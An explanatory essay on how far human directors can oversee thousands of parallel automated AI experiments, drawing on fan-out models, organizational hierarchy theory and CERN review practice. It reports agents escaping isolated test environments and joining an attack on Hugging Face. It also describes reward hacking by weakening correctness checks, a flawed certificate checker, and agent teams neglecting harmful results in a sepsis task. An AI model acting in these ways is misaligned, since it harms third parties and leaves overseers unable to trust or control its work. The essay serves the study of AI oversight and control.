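# Limits of human oversight over thousands of parallel automated AI experiments

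## Thousands of automated experiments and what human oversight of them involves

Human oversight of automated experiments means directing, checking and, if necessary, halting research that AI systems carry out by themselves. Until recently, people who wanted an experiment done had to do it themselves or work alongside those who did, so they knew most of what had happened. In 2026, companies began setting hundreds or thousands of AI systems to work on one research problem at once. A single day of that work can produce more text than a person could read in several years, which raises the question of how much of it the person in charge can still know about and control.

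### What an automated experiment is

An *experiment* here is one run with a defined question. In AI research, a typical experiment is to train a small model with one change and measure the effect. The experiment is automated when an *agent* does it. An agent is an AI model connected to tools that plans and carries out many steps without a person acting in between. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes agents as language models with tools, "run in a loop". Agents work mainly through this loop, in which the model reads what has happened so far and picks an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model reads again.

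Suppose an AI agent looks through earlier results and proposes testing whether a small language model learns better if it sees its easiest training texts first. The agent edits the training script so that the texts arrive in order of difficulty, submits the job to a cluster of machines and reads the log while the job runs. If the job crashes, the agent looks for the bug and resubmits. When training ends, it compares the new model's error with that of a model that saw the same texts in random order, and then writes a report. A finished experiment therefore consists of code, logs, data and a page or two of prose in which the agent gives its own account of the code, logs and data.

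Many agents can carry out that sequence at the same time. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a company can load it onto as many machines as it can pay for and give each copy its own instructions and its own record of what it has done. Adding a copy requires no hiring or onboarding. Many experiments, such as a thousand variations on a training script, don't depend on one another's results and can run side by side, so computing power is the main limit on how many run at once.

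Even two researchers can use AI agents to produce work faster than they can review it. Gusev and Bernal Neira, both at Purdue University, gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a description of a topic or field, access to its papers, some computing tools and a standing instruction to make correct, useful progress and not stop. A fresh agent reviewed every result. Within weeks the two researchers had notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science, and they estimate that a full review would take them months. They have found no major scientific error in what they have checked so far, which is encouraging, but the unchecked work could still contain one.

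### Two large runs

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without bound in a finite time, and the agents proved that they can when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on the order of 10,000 agents worked at once and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote approximately 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that this is roughly 100 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 3,000 years to read them all.

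OpenAI's staff chose the targets, which were all the open Millennium problems and a few others, and gave different groups of agents different versions of each. After some 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to consolidate the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. Staff therefore steered the work during the run, but even the consolidated view of what the agents had found came from another AI system. The check on the final proof did not depend on human reading either. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, spent a further 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a formal language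 in which a computer verifies every step. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

Two weeks later Anthropic announced a smaller run with less steering. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes it as done "with only high-level direction from our scientists". In a single research brief, the team told Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The remaining figures come from Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026), which takes them from Anthropic's preprint. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human intervention and used 949 agent sessions and 215.6 million tokens. One agent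 planned and carried out each task, another checked the work, and the agents added further tasks themselves. They recovered about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 candidate families of partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. Human scientists then did all the laboratory work, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026).

A person can read nineteen reports, but the agents alone decided what to leave out of them. The discovery, an enzyme gene beside a long array of repeated DNA, came from a side path, when an agent looking at raw sequence noted that it could see the repeats "by eye". A slightly different agent might have moved on, and nobody would have known that it had missed anything. How much people guided the search is also in dispute. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*,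 reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, suspects people guided it more than Anthropic suggested.

### Why AI development is the hard case

Most experiments in AI development have no check as reliable as a proof checker in mathematics or a laboratory test of what an enzyme does. They end in a score, and it takes judgement to decide whether the score means what it seems to mean. They also happen entirely in software, so an agent can carry out a whole experiment. Their results are used to develop the next generation of models, including those that will run and review later experiments, so an undetected error can affect both later models and later research.

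Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark (June 2026), describes a test the company runs with each model release. Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold on the same task.

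That test has a fixed goal. In another project, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and designed every experiment themselves. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 in computing, or a little over $22 an hour. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, a limitation that a high score can hide.

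Doing the work, then, costs very little human time. Checking it still does. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 (Favaro and Clark grant that this overstates the gain in productivity), and human code review has become a new bottleneck there. Favaro and Clark connect this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a process gets faster. If people spend a fraction *r* of a project's time on review, and AI makes everything else *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

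1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*).

If review takes a fifth of a project's time and everything else becomes ten times faster, the whole project becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even if everything else were instantaneous, the project would be only five times faster. An organization that wants more than that has to review faster or review less, and reviewing less is much easier to arrange.

Competition and curiosity both push in that direction, and the pace is picking up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded after an eleven-week examination that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate depends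 on the method, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. A doubling is a fair central guess for well-specified tasks. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

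A doubling of the pace of AI progress may imply a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates the size of that increase. Progress comes from computing power and better algorithms, and only the algorithms are arriving faster, so they must be arriving perhaps two to three times faster for overall progress to double. Finding them takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that output grows with the square root of their product, a two- to threefold gain from labour alone needs four to nine times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, raises the estimate to roughly ten times because ideas are getting harder to find, with considerable uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times, though people tend to overestimate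 such gains.

Cotra describes a tenfold gain as a researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside, thinking, reading and typing ten times faster. This may be about right as a measure of output, but it is wrong for oversight in one respect, because nobody actually reads ten times faster. If the work grows tenfold and the hours spent reading it stay the same, the share that a person sees falls to a tenth of what it was.

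### Three jobs

It helps to split oversight into three jobs, since a person can do one of them well and another hardly at all.

One part of oversight is choosing what the agents investigate. The *director* is the person answerable for that choice, and a supervisor's *span of control* is the number of subordinates, human or AI, whom they direct. People chose the direction in both September runs, though only in general terms. There is some evidence that they are still better at this than models. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone on a detour, picked because the human choice left room for improvement. It showed various models the work up to that point, and a separate Claude judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's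 move was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

Oversight also involves checking whether the results are sound and the agents' conduct is acceptable. An unsound result may come from a bug, luck or *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. In Anthropic's speed test, for example, an agent could record a fast time by quietly weakening the correctness checks. Conduct needs a separate check because an agent can reach a correct answer through behaviour that nobody would have allowed. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environments and reached the internet. About 700 of them joined an attack on the live systems of Hugging Face, an online host for AI models and data, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira.

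The basic tool of oversight is the *audit*, a close examination of one experiment that checks its code, logs and data as well as its report. An audit depends on *provenance*, the recorded link from a reported number back to the run and files that produced it. Audits use up *review capacity*, the hours of competent human attention available for examining experiments in a given period. The *audit budget* is the share of experiments that reviewers can audit with that capacity. The attention has to be competent, and Gusev and Bernal Neira admit that they may lack the ability, as well as the time, to judge some of their agents' results. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save time with AI use more than a quarter of the saved time to check its output.

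The remaining job is authorizing work and stopping it. A director can decide on each experiment separately or use *bulk approval*, one decision or a rapid series of decisions that authorizes many proposals together. The director can also set up an *automatic gate*, a software rule that stops or blocks an experiment without a human decision. Under any of these methods, a person can have *formal authority*, the right to decide, without much *real authority*, actual influence over what gets decided. Anthropic's scientists had the right to redirect the DNA search at any time during its 21.5 hours but gave it no input until it was over. OpenAI's staff stepped in repeatedly. These approaches involve very different amounts of control, though neither is obviously wrong for searching a database or attempting a proof.

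### Ten thousand experiments and one director

A single director responsible for 10,000 experiments a day would have 28,800 seconds in an eight-hour workday, or about 2.9 seconds per experiment. At 250 words a minute, that is enough time to read twelve words, about the length of the title of the agent's report.

This load is plausible. OpenAI had about that many agents running at once in September, and 10,000 agents that each finish one small experiment a day would put a director in this position. If anything, 2.9 seconds per experiment is an overestimate, because it assumes that the director has no meetings and never tires, and it has to cover all three jobs. A sensible director would divide the day unevenly, but the total time is fixed, so an hour spent on one experiment uses up the time for 1,250.

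## How many experiments one person can direct

The figure of 2.9 seconds comes from dividing the director's day equally among all the experiments. Most experiments need no attention while they run, so a director could deal only with those that have finished, failed or gone off course. Robotics researchers have studied the same arrangement, with one operator and several robots, for more than twenty years, and they have a formula for how many robots the operator can handle.

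### The fan-out formula

The formula goes back to 2003, when Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, asked how much of a person's attention a robot takes up. Suppose a robot can work unattended for a time *N* before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and the operator then needs a time *A* to set it right. Each cycle lasts *N* + *A*, and the operator is busy for *A* of it, so one robot takes up a fraction *A*/(*N* + *A*) of the operator's time. The number of robots that would fill all of that time, which Olsen and Goodrich call *fan-out*, is the inverse of the fraction:

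number directed = (*N* + *A*)/*A* = *N*/*A* + 1.

The 1 is the robot the operator is attending to, and *N*/*A* is the number that can run in the meantime. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used the same idea to work out the largest team one person can manage and which mixes of robots are feasible.

If an experiment runs unattended for 60 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can direct 60/5 + 1 = 13 of them. For one person to direct 1,000, with the same 5 minutes for each, every experiment would have to run unattended for 999 × 5 minutes, or about 83 hours, of that person's working time. At eight hours a day, that is more than ten working days, so each experiment would have to run unattended for about two weeks at a time.

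Some training runs do last that long, but a longer run doesn't necessarily help one person get more done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an engineer can raise a robot's unattended time just by slowing it down, which lets the operator direct more robots that each do less. Similarly, a robot that takes its orders in formal logic might work alone for hours, but writing the orders could take more time than they save the operator. A director who writes a very detailed research brief faces the same tradeoff.

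The attention time also doesn't stay at 5 minutes as the number of experiments grows. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), divide it into four parts: working out which robot needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. They expect the first two to take longer with more robots. They also timed simulated robots in advance to see how long each could run before it got stuck, but the times were consistently too high. In real use, operators stepped in early when they saw trouble coming, or set shorter tasks because they didn't trust the robots with longer ones. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, therefore separate the time a robot can run by itself from the time a person thinks it can. A director could easily make the opposite mistake and leave an experiment running too long, because an operator can see a robot heading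 for a dead end, whereas a director may see nothing until the report arrives.

### Problems that wait

The formula also assumes that the operator responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time *W* that a vehicle in trouble spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed:

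number directed = *N*/(*A* + *W*) + 1.

In the example above, 10 minutes of waiting would cut the number from 13 to 5.

Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones waited for their operator's attention. Twelve people, most of them serving or trainee officers, each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The drones followed a prepared plan, which the operators had to change when targets or threats changed. Each group of three had a different level of automation, and each person did an easier and a harder half-hour session. Drones lost an average of 264 seconds to problems the operator hadn't noticed and 35 seconds to queues. Including these waits lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise in the harder session by 36% to 67%.

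The 36% loss came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. People struggled most with a version that highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, because they became absorbed in improving the schedule and missed drones that needed them. With three people in each group, the percentages are rough, but the gap between unnoticed problems and queues is large enough to take seriously. It is also a bad sign for experiments, because an experiment that used the wrong data can finish on time with a tidy report, whereas a drone circling in the wrong place is visible on a map.

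Fan-out is also a flawed target because it leaves the operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Applying that limit reduces the 13 experiments to nine, before accounting for any waiting.

### One person and a hundred robots

In earlier simulation studies summarized by Cummings and Mitchell, one person controlled one to 12 aircraft or one to eight ground vehicles. But in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Their evidence comes from a November 2021 field exercise, the last in a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. A "swarm commander" in a virtual-reality headset sent small drones and ground vehicles through an army training site built like a town to search buildings,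 locate a target and deal with mock hostile devices.

On the main days of measurement, the commander directed 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones through the same interface. The session with the most vehicles, 140 real and 60 simulated, had two commanders. Software estimated the commander's workload every few seconds from sensor recordings of heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates reached the overload range. In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says the spells of high workload typically lasted three to five minutes.

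This is good evidence that an expert can do the job. It is weaker evidence about anyone else, because both commanders had helped to develop the system since 2017. The workload figures are also partly modelled. No eye tracker fitted the headset, so the visual load, probably the heaviest part of the job, was estimated with an older model of a person supervising a single aircraft. The commander also had help from other people, who watched for safety, changed batteries and relayed messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), which describes a team in the same programme, lists five human roles, including an engineer responsible for the health of the swarm.

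The commander could handle so many vehicles because nobody was driving them individually. Adams compares the job to calling plays as a quarterback. The commander might order a search of a building, and software would choose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, plan their routes and replace drones whose batteries ran low. Launching a prepared mission plan barely changed the commander's workload.

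The commander gave up detailed knowledge of individual robots, and getting it back took effort and attention. In one session the software assigned real and simulated drones alike, and the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the crew on the ground. Choosing vehicles individually left the commanders "stuck in the mud", with no attention for anything larger. At another point the position reports arrived at least half a minute late, but the commander kept sending vehicles out and later described it as "flying blind".

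Adams argues that operators shouldn't see everything, just as someone using a cash machine doesn't need to know how the bank moves the money. That seems right for drones, because two drones with the same camera are interchangeable and the operator mainly needs to know whether one of them has searched the building. But the swarm is a much better model for keeping experiments running than for interpreting them. Experiments are less interchangeable than drones because each is meant to answer a different question, and the details a director doesn't see may include the reason an answer is wrong.

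### Three research projects

*Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at Meta that propose changes to the company's recommendation models, write the code, run the training and analyse the results. One cycle often takes three to seven days, much of it training. In the supervised mode, a researcher chooses the idea and reviews the implementation, and the agents do the rest. Li and colleagues say that hands-on work has fallen from hours or days per idea to minutes, and that a researcher can now cover more than a dozen ideas with the attention one used to require.

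The twelvefold saving that Li and colleagues claim is per idea, so it does not directly give the number of ideas one person can direct. If an idea used to take eight hours of attention, it would now take 40 minutes. If each idea needs 40 minutes of attention in a cycle of five working days, the fan-out formula gives 60 ideas at once. This figure is only an illustration, because Li and colleagues report no measured times.

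Over 31 rounds of experiments on one model, the agents repeatedly had to recover from operational failures, such as a job sent to the wrong hardware. They keep a "playbook", a text file of procedures that work and mistakes to avoid, and as it filled up, repairs fell from 4.0 per round to 1.3. When the underlying model changed, five rounds in a row needed repairs, and then the rate fell to 0.5. How long experiments can run unattended therefore depends on how familiar the work is, and a change that affects every experiment could bring a director dozens of problems at once. At one stage, the agents that monitored training also kept stopping without an alert after three to five hours because their working context had filled up. Another agent noticed and replaced the mechanism, but until then this was the kind of unnoticed failure that harmed the drone operators' performance most.

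In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) left still more to the agent, which designed an image-recognition model through about 100 sequential experiments over ten weeks. The complete record of human involvement has nine entries, including issuing the original brief and ending the project, and none of them shows a person choosing an experiment.

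Those nine interventions took very little effort but still had a lot of influence on the research. The agent's results plateaued for dozens of experiments, then improved again after people gave it access to published research, though other instructions changed at the same time. When people later listed five example directions, the agent tried adaptations of all five. They had also told it to keep a change only if it beat the best result so far. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's preference for small, safe steps to that rule, an effect people hadn't intended. This was a single run with a single agent, so the size of these effects could be quite different elsewhere.

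None of this required a person to understand every result. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimated how long that would take for the output of their own agents, which ran on four subscriptions costing $800 a month in total. They grouped the output into 45 potential papers, 22 of them complete drafts, and eight proposed programmes of laboratory experiments. They assumed that checking each of these 53 items would take three working days, which they think is probably too low. At that rate, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to check a few weeks of output. If the output took four weeks to produce, keeping up with it would have required eight full-time reviewers. The agents were not working at full capacity, since the researchers estimate that they spent most of the time waiting for usage limits to reset.

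In one case, the agents reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 optimization benchmark problems. A quick look wouldn't have revealed the error, because the bounds had passed their check. In a later audit, another agent found that the program checking the certificates had been accepting invalid steps. Only 188 of the bounds passed a recheck, and a new run with the repaired method certified 203.

### Does human effort grow with the work?

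One might expect better agents to reduce the human share of the work almost to nothing. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that it will stay in proportion to the amount of work. Liang treats a task as *E* separate decisions. For a fraction *ν* of them, the agent can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. Checking the output, correcting errors and dividing up the task add average costs per decision of *c*<sub>v</sub>, *c*<sub>c</sub> and *c*<sub>d</sub>. Total human effort is then

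*H* = (*ν* + *c*<sub>v</sub> + *c*<sub>c</sub> + *c*<sub>d</sub>) × *E*.

Better agents make the terms in the brackets smaller, but doubling the work still doubles the effort unless all four are zero. If 10,000 experiments a day involve one decision each, and 1% of those decisions need five minutes of a person's thought, the resulting 100 decisions take 500 minutes, slightly more than an eight-hour day.

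Liang's simulations show effort rising in a straight line, but Liang acknowledges that they only run the model and can't prove it. The argument therefore depends on its assumptions, several of which look weak. One is that each decision takes separate effort, yet Safdar and Saadeldin's rule about which changes to keep took a sentence or two to write and shaped about 100 experiments. Liang accepts that high-level instructions can save a great deal of effort, but still expects effort to grow almost in proportion to the work, and gives little support for this.

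The argument also assumes that agents don't learn during a task. Liang thinks such learning is the most likely way for the argument to fail, and writes that no current system shows it. Meta's playbooks are a partial counterexample, because the agents get better at the work without any change to the underlying model. But they mostly learn how to avoid operational failures, which is different from learning what a researcher would find interesting.

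The effort spent on checking can also fall faster than Liang suggests. If each step of an agent's work succeeds 99% of the time, a person who wants at least an 80% chance of an error-free stretch has to check every 22 steps, or every 223 steps if the success rate is 99.9%. Liang stresses that each extra "nine" of reliability takes about as much engineering as the one before, but each also makes the unattended stretch about ten times longer. By the fan-out formula, one person can then direct nearly ten times as many agents. Some checks, such as computer verification of a proof, need no human reading.

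In March 2026 Liang expected AI to be "mediocre at pushing the frontier", but by September OpenAI's agents had produced their computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down under an outside force. This weakens the core of Liang's argument less than one might think. A problem in mathematics can be new to everybody and still leave no doubt about what counts as a solution, so in Liang's sense it contains almost no novelty. "Make the model better at answering medical questions" leaves much more open, such as whether the director would accept a gain that made the answers twice as long, or worse in every language but English. People often discover such preferences only when they see a result they dislike. Strict proportionality is far from established, but experiments in AI development will probably keep producing questions that only the director can answer.

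### Understanding, exceptions and goals

The number of experiments one person can direct depends on what directing involves. If the director has to understand each experiment well enough to vouch for it, the number is small. A director who spends three days on each paper-length result can check 80 in a year of 240 working days. If a small experiment takes an hour to check, the director can check eight in a full day. Faster agents don't change these figures, because the director's time is spent reading and thinking. Delegating some of the checking to other people, or to agents that act as managers, increases the total, but the director then understands only part of the work.

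A director who handles only exceptions can cover far more experiments, and the limit depends on how often they need help. Someone who spends 70% of an eight-hour day on exceptions, at five minutes each, can handle 67. In the last and best phase of Meta's measurements, one round in six needed an operational repair. If every such repair went to a person, the director could cover about 400 experiments a day. To cover 10,000, no more than one experiment in 150 could need help. These figures include only detected problems, and the drone study gives good reason to worry about undetected ones.

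There is no obvious limit on how many experiments a person can direct if they only set goals. OpenAI's staff could have given the same instructions to 100,000 agents instead of 10,000. But there are still limits on how many goals a person can think through and how soon they can tell that a goal was a bad one. Recognizing a bad goal requires some knowledge of the results, which at this scale will usually reach the director through a summary.

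## Management layers between a person and the experiments

Spending an hour on each of 10,000 experiments a day would take 1,250 people working eight hours a day. Few organizations will hire that many, so a director will delegate mostly to AI agents, arranged in layers as in a company. The director instructs a few manager agents, which instruct further managers, and the agents at the bottom run the experiments.

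Layers extend a person's reach very quickly. If everyone has the same span of control *s*, and there are *L* layers below the director, the bottom layer contains

*s*<sup>*L*</sup> workers.

With a span of 10 direct reports, four layers below the director are enough for 10,000 agents. The first three layers contain 10, 100 and 1,000 managers, and the fourth contains the agents running the experiments. With a span of 100, two layers are enough, and the number of managers falls from 1,110 to 100.

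### Losses on the way down

The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) that "control loss" keeps firms from growing without limit. If each subordinate carries out a fraction *α* of what their superior intends, the losses compound at each layer, and the share of the director's intentions that is carried out after *L* layers is *α*<sup>*L*</sup>.

If *α* is 90%, four layers leave 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and two layers leave 81%. But with two layers, each manager has 100 reports instead of 10, and a tenth as much attention for each. Agents face this limit too, because they can take in only so much text at once. If this lowered *α* from 90% to 81%, two layers would leave the same 66% as four. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, describe the same tradeoff and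 conclude that a wider span can either help or hurt. For agents, 90% is only an illustration, and the real figure surely varies with the task.

Using one span for every layer is also a simplification. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* presents a model in which spans should usually widen towards the bottom. But the best spans are equal when only delays matter and wages don't, and cheap agents come fairly close to that case.

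Williamson's idea of control loss rests partly on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass a story or a drawing along a chain. In one chain, 18 people each redrew the previous person's sketch, and an owl turned into a recognizable cat. Participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

Agents can avoid this kind of loss on the way down, because software can send the director's brief to all 10,000 of them word for word, though somebody still has to shorten the reports that go back up. A manager also has to divide the brief into smaller jobs. A goal such as better medical answers might become ten jobs, each sensible in itself, with nobody responsible for how the results fit together. Even an agent that has the full brief can attend only to its own job.

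Adding management layers can still be worthwhile despite control loss. With a span of 10 and 90% fidelity, each added layer gives the director ten times as many workers and nine times as much of the intended work. Williamson's firm stops growing because it has to pay ten times as many workers for nine times the intended work. Agents are cheap, so an organization that uses them has much less reason to stop. Williamson's model treats the remaining third of the work as lost output. In research the harm can be greater, because an experiment that answers the wrong question still produces a result that somebody may rely on.

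Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further and argue that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that the person at the top no longer has the information to work out what is wrong. This is best taken as a conjecture, because their support for it is a simulation in which the quality of communication changes over time. They cite a later mathematical refutation to reject an objection by the economists Calvo and Wellisz, who argued that loss of control doesn't limit a firm's size if workers can't tell when somebody is monitoring them. Part of the objection is still useful, because a director who can look at any experiment without warning doesn't depend entirely on the chain of managers.

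### Passing up only the hard problems

Another economist, Luis Garicano, proposed a more hopeful model of hierarchy in 2000. In it, workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to a manager, who knows how to solve rarer ones and passes on whatever is still too hard. This is management by exception. If each worker meets one problem a day and can't solve a fraction *p* of them, and a manager spends a fraction *h* of the day on each problem that comes up, one manager can serve

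1 / (*h* × *p*) workers.

Halving the share of problems that workers can't solve therefore doubles the manager's span.

Suppose each of 10,000 experiments runs into one problem, and each layer can solve 90% of the problems that reach it. The agents running the experiments solve 9,000 and pass up 1,000. Their managers solve 900 of those, a second layer of managers solves 90 more, and ten reach the director, who has 48 minutes for each. In Williamson's model, 90% is the share of the director's intentions that each layer carries out, so the director loses some control with every added layer. Here it is the share of problems each layer solves, and the layers make the director's job possible. A real hierarchy both carries out intentions and solves problems. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, report that early empirical work has confirmed many of the main implications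 of such problem-solving models, though for organizations of people.

The weak point of these management layers is that they rely on a worker to recognize a problem it can't solve, and an agent that has used the wrong data may not notice the mistake.

Suppose each layer notices only 80% of the problems it can't solve and treats the other 20% as solved. Of the 1,000 hard problems at the bottom, 200 end up in finished reports. The two layers of managers let through about 17 more, and only about five problems reach the director instead of ten. The director has fewer problems to handle even though more than 200 results are faulty, so a low number of reported problems is weak evidence that the work is going well.

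### How 3,000 physicists check a paper

At CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, thousands of people jointly produce results that all of them are willing to sign. The ATLAS and CMS collaborations run the two largest general-purpose detectors at the laboratory's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. ATLAS's *The Collaboration* reports more than 5,500 members, including 3,000 scientific authors, at more than 170 institutions. CMS has more than 6,000 members.

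ATLAS's Collaboration Board, in which each institute has one vote, elects a spokesperson every two years, for at most two terms. The conveners who coordinate the working groups are instead appointed, typically for two years, according to Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues (2020), in *A continuous integration and web framework*.

Before an ATLAS paper goes to a journal, it passes through several internal reviews. A small team does the analysis, supervised by the conveners, and a separate editorial board reviews it and decides whether it is worth publishing. The draft then goes to the whole collaboration twice, with a meeting after each round. Finally, the chair of the publication committee and the spokesperson, or the spokesperson's delegate, approve it. CMS has a similar process, with a review committee of typically three people, and any member can look up which analyses are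 under way and who is doing them.

Symmetry's *Behind the scenes of the CMS experiment's 1000th paper* follows one analysis through this process. The team was looking for a rare event that produces three heavy particles at once. The physicists kept the decisive data hidden from themselves until a review committee had approved their methods. They then spent four months on further review, during which every member of CMS could comment. Some non-specialist colleagues misread the results, and the team realized that the paper invited a misleading interpretation none of them had considered.

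This checking is very good but slow. CMS published its 899th paper in March 2019 and submitted its 1,000th in June 2020, so about 3,000 scientists were completing roughly seven papers a month. A company could copy the arrangement with agents in every role and run it thousands of times faster, but it would be harder to reproduce what makes the checking work.

Much of the value of human review comes from independent judgement. Reviewers who trained in different places and work for different institutes tend to notice different things. Agents that run on the same model are likely to share its blind spots, so a thousand of them may add little to the judgement of one. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites an experiment in which only about 5% of 4,000 research ideas from a language model were not duplicates. The models in that experiment are now old, but different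 instructions alone are unlikely to make copies of one model independent reviewers.

Boaz Klima, who chaired the CMS publications committee, told Symmetry that a mistake would put the reputations of thousands of scientists at risk. An agent that exists only for one task has no career at stake, though designers can give agents lasting records, as Asaria and colleagues do in their society of AI principal investigators.

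Finally, people at CERN can object without asking permission. In *How do Large Collaborations Work?*, Nordberg (2022) advises collaborations to respect "the Dukes of Doubt rather than Kings of Truth" and explains that ATLAS's management can't dictate decisions. Because its scientists also largely choose their own research, ATLAS is a poor model for a director who wants 10,000 agents to follow a plan. It can serve as a model for checking results, but only if reviewers are willing to question work outside their own assignment, and agents in teams often aren't.

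### Nobody's job

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to small hierarchies of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but the data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise. In the team version, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent.

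With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and five points or less for the other two models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while teams using the other models fell 12 to 17 points short of single agents. Tests of a single agent, or of a team on another task, would therefore have been a poor way to predict how a team would behave.

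The teams weren't simply incompetent, since treating fewer patients saves money and they had also been told to save money. But with a single layer of management, the same instructions led to a very different compromise, and a director who had tested only single agents would have had no reason to expect it.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which people, or here agents, leave a problem alone because it seems to be somebody else's. Based on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts, teams ran the complete program on real data less often than single agents, noticed harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix the ones they noticed. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The link was much weaker on the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the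 gap for only one model.

Many obvious remedies failed on the sepsis task. Adding a reviewer for each piece of code didn't close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did making every agent responsible for overall safety, or requiring agents to take any concern to the manager. That last remedy is management by exception. It probably failed because an agent can't report a problem it hasn't noticed, and an agent with an eighth of the program may never see the whole program run. The same problem threatens Garicano's model. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the AI models.

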